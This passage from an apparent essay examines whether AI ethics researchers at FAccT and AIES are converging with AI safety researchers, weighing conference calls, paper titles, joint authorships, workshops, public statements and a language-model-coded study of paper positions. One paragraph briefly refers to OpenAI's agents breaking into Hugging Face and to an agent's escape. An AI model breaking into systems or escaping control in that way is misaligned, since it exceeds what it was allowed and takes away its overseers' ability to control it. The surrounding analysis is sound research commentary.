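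This isn't good evidence of a turn toward frontier evaluations. The evaluation area in FAccT's call for papers covers audits of any data, model or system for fairness, privacy, safety or other effects, so it would include audits of hiring programs, which are some of the field's oldest work. The rise in submissions doesn't show which subjects grew, and the chairs noted that other conferences were also struggling to find enough reviewers.

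FAccT is open to safety research that meets the ethics field's standards. Its call lists "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" as a topic, along with adversarial testing and value alignment, but excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns" and work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing. A mathematical proof about how a superintelligence would behave would probably be excluded on both grounds.

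Paper titles at FAccT are consistent with growing interest in AI agents, but the counts are too small to establish it. In the 2024 program, one title names AI agents, that of Chan and colleagues' paper on identifiers and logs, and another asks whether users should trust advanced AI assistants. Five titles in the 2025 program contain "agent" or "agents", but one of them uses "principal-agent", a term from economics, and another is about conversational agents, which may be ordinary chatbots. Counting titles also misses relevant work, such as a 2024 paper on how language models could escalate military conflicts.

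FAccT's 2026 proceedings include Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents, and a FAccT tutorial that year named agents' tool use as a frontier for guardrail research. Papers were due by January 13, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the 2027 program will be the first that can respond to the break-in. Reviewers may by then find it harder to dismiss an agent's escape as hypothetical.

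Fairness researchers have also taken the subject to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where Tang, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) held a workshop called *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* in April 2026. At least five of the eight organizers had papers in FAccT's 2024 or 2025 programs. The workshop's title applies the field's traditional question to new systems. This is a clear change of subject, but it doesn't commit the organizers to safety researchers' views about where AI is heading.

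### New alliances and old ones

Joint papers are stronger evidence of an alliance, because writing one takes months and requires people to agree on a text. FAccT has published several. In 2024 Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter a year earlier, helped write a FAccT paper on the access that auditors need. A researcher at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative co-wrote another FAccT paper that year, on how to measure fairness.

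Casper and Sayash Kapoor helped write a 2025 FAccT paper on whether AI makes biological attacks easier. So did Andrew Strait, who had also helped write the prize-winning study of New York's law on auditing hiring software. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want much this kind of cooperation. But Casper, Krueger and Chan each appear more than once in these programs, so the handful of joint papers may reflect only a few people's willingness to work with the other community.

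Some of this began before the recent progress in agents. At FAccT 2024, Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society and others ran a workshop on what sociotechnical safety was and what participants wanted it to be.

Social events are weaker evidence. FAccT (2026) listed 13 that community members had organized around the Montreal conference, including an AI Safety Social on June 27 for the city's safety researchers to meet FAccT's participants. Earlier that day, there was a lunch for people resisting "violent and authoritarian forms of AI", with Alex Hanna as one of the contacts. The conference's community program also invited sessions on militarism, surveillance and state violence, so the interest in safety has not displaced the field's older political concerns.

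Public statements offer only partial evidence that the two communities have moved closer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". An ethics scholar could sign either without accepting much of what safety researchers believe. For example, someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates its models' powers and someone who thinks those models may kill everyone can agree that the company isn't safe. To learn how many ethics scholars signed, researchers could compare the signatories with the people who have published at FAccT and AIES, and then check whether those who signed go on to work with safety researchers.

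### What papers reveal about belief

Neither bibliometric study measured whether ethics scholars had raised their estimate of what AI can do. The closest evidence comes from the 163 engaged papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study. The researchers had a second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record each paper's position on the risks and remedies it discussed. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, 71 percent were full endorsements and 26 percent were endorsements with conditions. Only 17, or 1.4 percent, rejected a risk as overstated or misdescribed, or a remedy as inadequate or harmful.

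That is less disagreement than the arguments of 2023 would suggest. But the papers come from the small minority that took the other field seriously enough to discuss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not check these codes against independent human judgments. And a scholar can endorse a risk without thinking AI is very capable, as Mitchell and her co-authors did when they warned that error-prone agents could be dangerous.

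A better way to find out would be to survey the same FAccT and AIES authors each year, asking whether an agent could finish a week-long programming job unsupervised, or how likely people are to lose control of AI by 2035. The survey should also include people who have stopped submitting to those conferences. If skeptics leave while newcomers with a higher opinion of AI arrive, the field's average opinion of AI will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.
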